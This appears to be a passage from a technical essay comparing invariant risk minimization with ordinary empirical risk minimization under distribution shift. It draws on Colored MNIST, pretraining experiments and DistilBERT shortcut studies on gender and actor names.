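The closing dialogue of *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* offers two possible explanations for IRM's failure to beat ERM on DomainBed, either of which would be enough. The first is that people labeled the images in DomainBed's datasets, so $P(Y\mid X)$ should be nearly the same in every domain. The second is that photographs and sketches of birds may have such different features that no representation makes them overlap, which would leave IRM with nothing to compare.

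The argument therefore predicts ERM's good results on such benchmarks, but these results are weak evidence for it because they would also appear if IRM's penalty were too hard to optimize, or if natural environments were too few or too similar. The four versions of Colored MNIST are a better test because they change the type of shift while keeping the images, networks and penalty range the same.

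Model selection makes the comparison harder still. When a spurious feature improves predictions in every training environment, a method that discards it scores worse on validation data from those environments. Someone choosing by these scores would pick ERM on Colored MNIST, where it gets 87.4% to IRM's 70.8%, and in all nine of Grunenwald and colleagues' experiments. Holding out one of Colored MNIST's two training environments for validation doesn't solve the problem, since color predicts the label more accurately than shape in both.

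Napoli and Borin measured how much performance is lost in model selection by comparing the saved versions of each model that did best on validation data from the training environments with those that did best in the new environment. For pipelines that changed the objective, architecture and pretraining together, selecting on validation data recovered 53% of the available gain across datasets and only 26% across positions, so it often missed better models.

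On some benchmarks, models with higher accuracy on ordinary test data also have higher accuracy on shifted data. Some researchers see this pattern as evidence that improving ordinary accuracy is enough. Others object that such benchmarks can't show whether a method has removed a spurious feature.

Colored MNIST shows how the relation between training and test accuracy depends on the shift. Suppose a model follows the shape on a share $s$ of images and the color on the rest. Its accuracy is $85-10s$ percent in the training environments and $10+65s$ percent in the test environment, so relying more on shape lowers training accuracy and raises test accuracy. Without label noise, the shape rule is always right, and relying more on shape raises both. We would therefore expect a positive relation between the two accuracies if the labels are stable and the core features are sufficient. Such a relation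 supports using ERM for shifts like the one in the benchmark, but it is little evidence about shifts that reverse a useful correlation.

### What larger scale changes

The ERM results on the four versions of Colored MNIST are also a small experiment on scale. With 60 times as much data, ERM's error rate fell from 47.3% to 8.2% under covariate shift. It fell only from 78.0% to 72.0% in the anticausal version, and rose slightly in the confounded version. More data from the same environments helped much more when the labeling rule was stable than when it changed.

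Large datasets usually also come from more sources, and this variety can help even when $P(Y\mid X)$ changes. In the original Colored MNIST, color predicts the wrong label for 15% of the pooled training images and shape does so for 25%, so ERM follows color. Suppose we add images from an environment like the test environment, where color predicts the wrong label 90% of the time. Once these images make up more than about 13% of the pool, the best classifier follows shape and is right 75% of the time in every environment. Without such images, ERM would still rely on color even if the dataset were much larger.

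Pretraining on a large general dataset can widen coverage in the same way. In their PACS experiments, Zhu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from a large CLIP model, which learns from images paired with text, and on features from a small DINOv2 model. The classifiers using CLIP features did much better on styles missing from the labeled training data. CLIP's training data probably included sketches, since its images come from the internet, even when the labeled data had none. But this comparison can't isolate the effect of coverage, because the two models also differ in size and training method. A cleaner test would train the same model on two equally large datasets, one with sketches and one without.

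Napoli and Borin's study comes closer to such a test on a small scale. They pretrained the same networks, with the same method, on either the training environments or a separate collection of sensor data. One method, TF-C, significantly improved accuracy across positions, by 1.9 points, when pretrained on the training environments. Averaged over all settings, pretraining on the separate collection gave accuracy 1.1 points lower than pretraining on the training environments, both across datasets and across positions. Extra data evidently doesn't help much unless it resembles the data that matter for the task.

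Results on videos of humans, animals and cartoon figures suggest the same thing. Dong and colleagues started from a video network pretrained on Kinetics-400, a large collection of human actions. ERM with all three kinds of input reached 73.3% accuracy when humans were the new environment and 76.5% for animals, but only 53.9% for cartoon figures. Models trained directly on cartoons reached 86.2%, so the actions are recognizable, and a large gap remained despite pretraining on real video.

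Pretraining also doesn't stop a model from learning a shortcut in its later training data. Grunenwald and colleagues tested this with biographies labeled by profession and gender. They paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one, added 25% label noise, and chose training examples so that gender matched the usual pattern 99% or 80% of the time. At test time, they reversed the pattern. Across ten pairs of professions, ERM averaged 43.4% accuracy and IRM averaged 78.8%.

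Both methods used the same fixed DistilBERT features, so those features contained enough information about the professions for a classifier to do much better than ERM did, as in the earlier experiments with last-layer retraining. ERM did worse when the professions were similar. It averaged 28.3% on the five most similar pairs and 58.4% on the five least similar, compared with 72.3% and 85.3% for IRM. When the text gives only weak evidence about the profession, a classifier is more likely to rely on gender instead. For attorneys and paralegals, ERM scored 8.4%, and even IRM scored only 47.1%, slightly worse than guessing.

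In another experiment, they added actors' names to 5% of film reviews. Morgan Freeman usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. These names already have associations from pretraining, unlike an arbitrary inserted word. The table shows accuracy on the same test reviews with different names added.

| Test reviews | ERM | IRM with a strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No name added | 75.9% | 71.6% |
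| Name agrees with the sentiment | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name disagrees with the sentiment | 57.4% | 67.1% |

The strong penalty made the classifier much less sensitive to the names, but its accuracy on the pooled test data was 70.4%, compared with 73.9% for ERM. A weaker penalty reached 74.5% but removed only about a fifth of the accuracy loss that misleading names caused. Removing the shortcut is therefore worthwhile only if misleading names are common enough or the mistakes they cause are serious enough.

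DistilBERT is tiny compared with current language models, and freezing its weights prevents its features from improving. A larger model might represent professions so clearly that gender adds little, which would shrink the failure as choosing less similar professions did, but it might also represent gender more clearly. Greater capacity is not guaranteed to help, since the larger image networks did no better on minority groups under ERM. Noisy labels can also make a shortcut useful for a model of any size, as in Colored MNIST.
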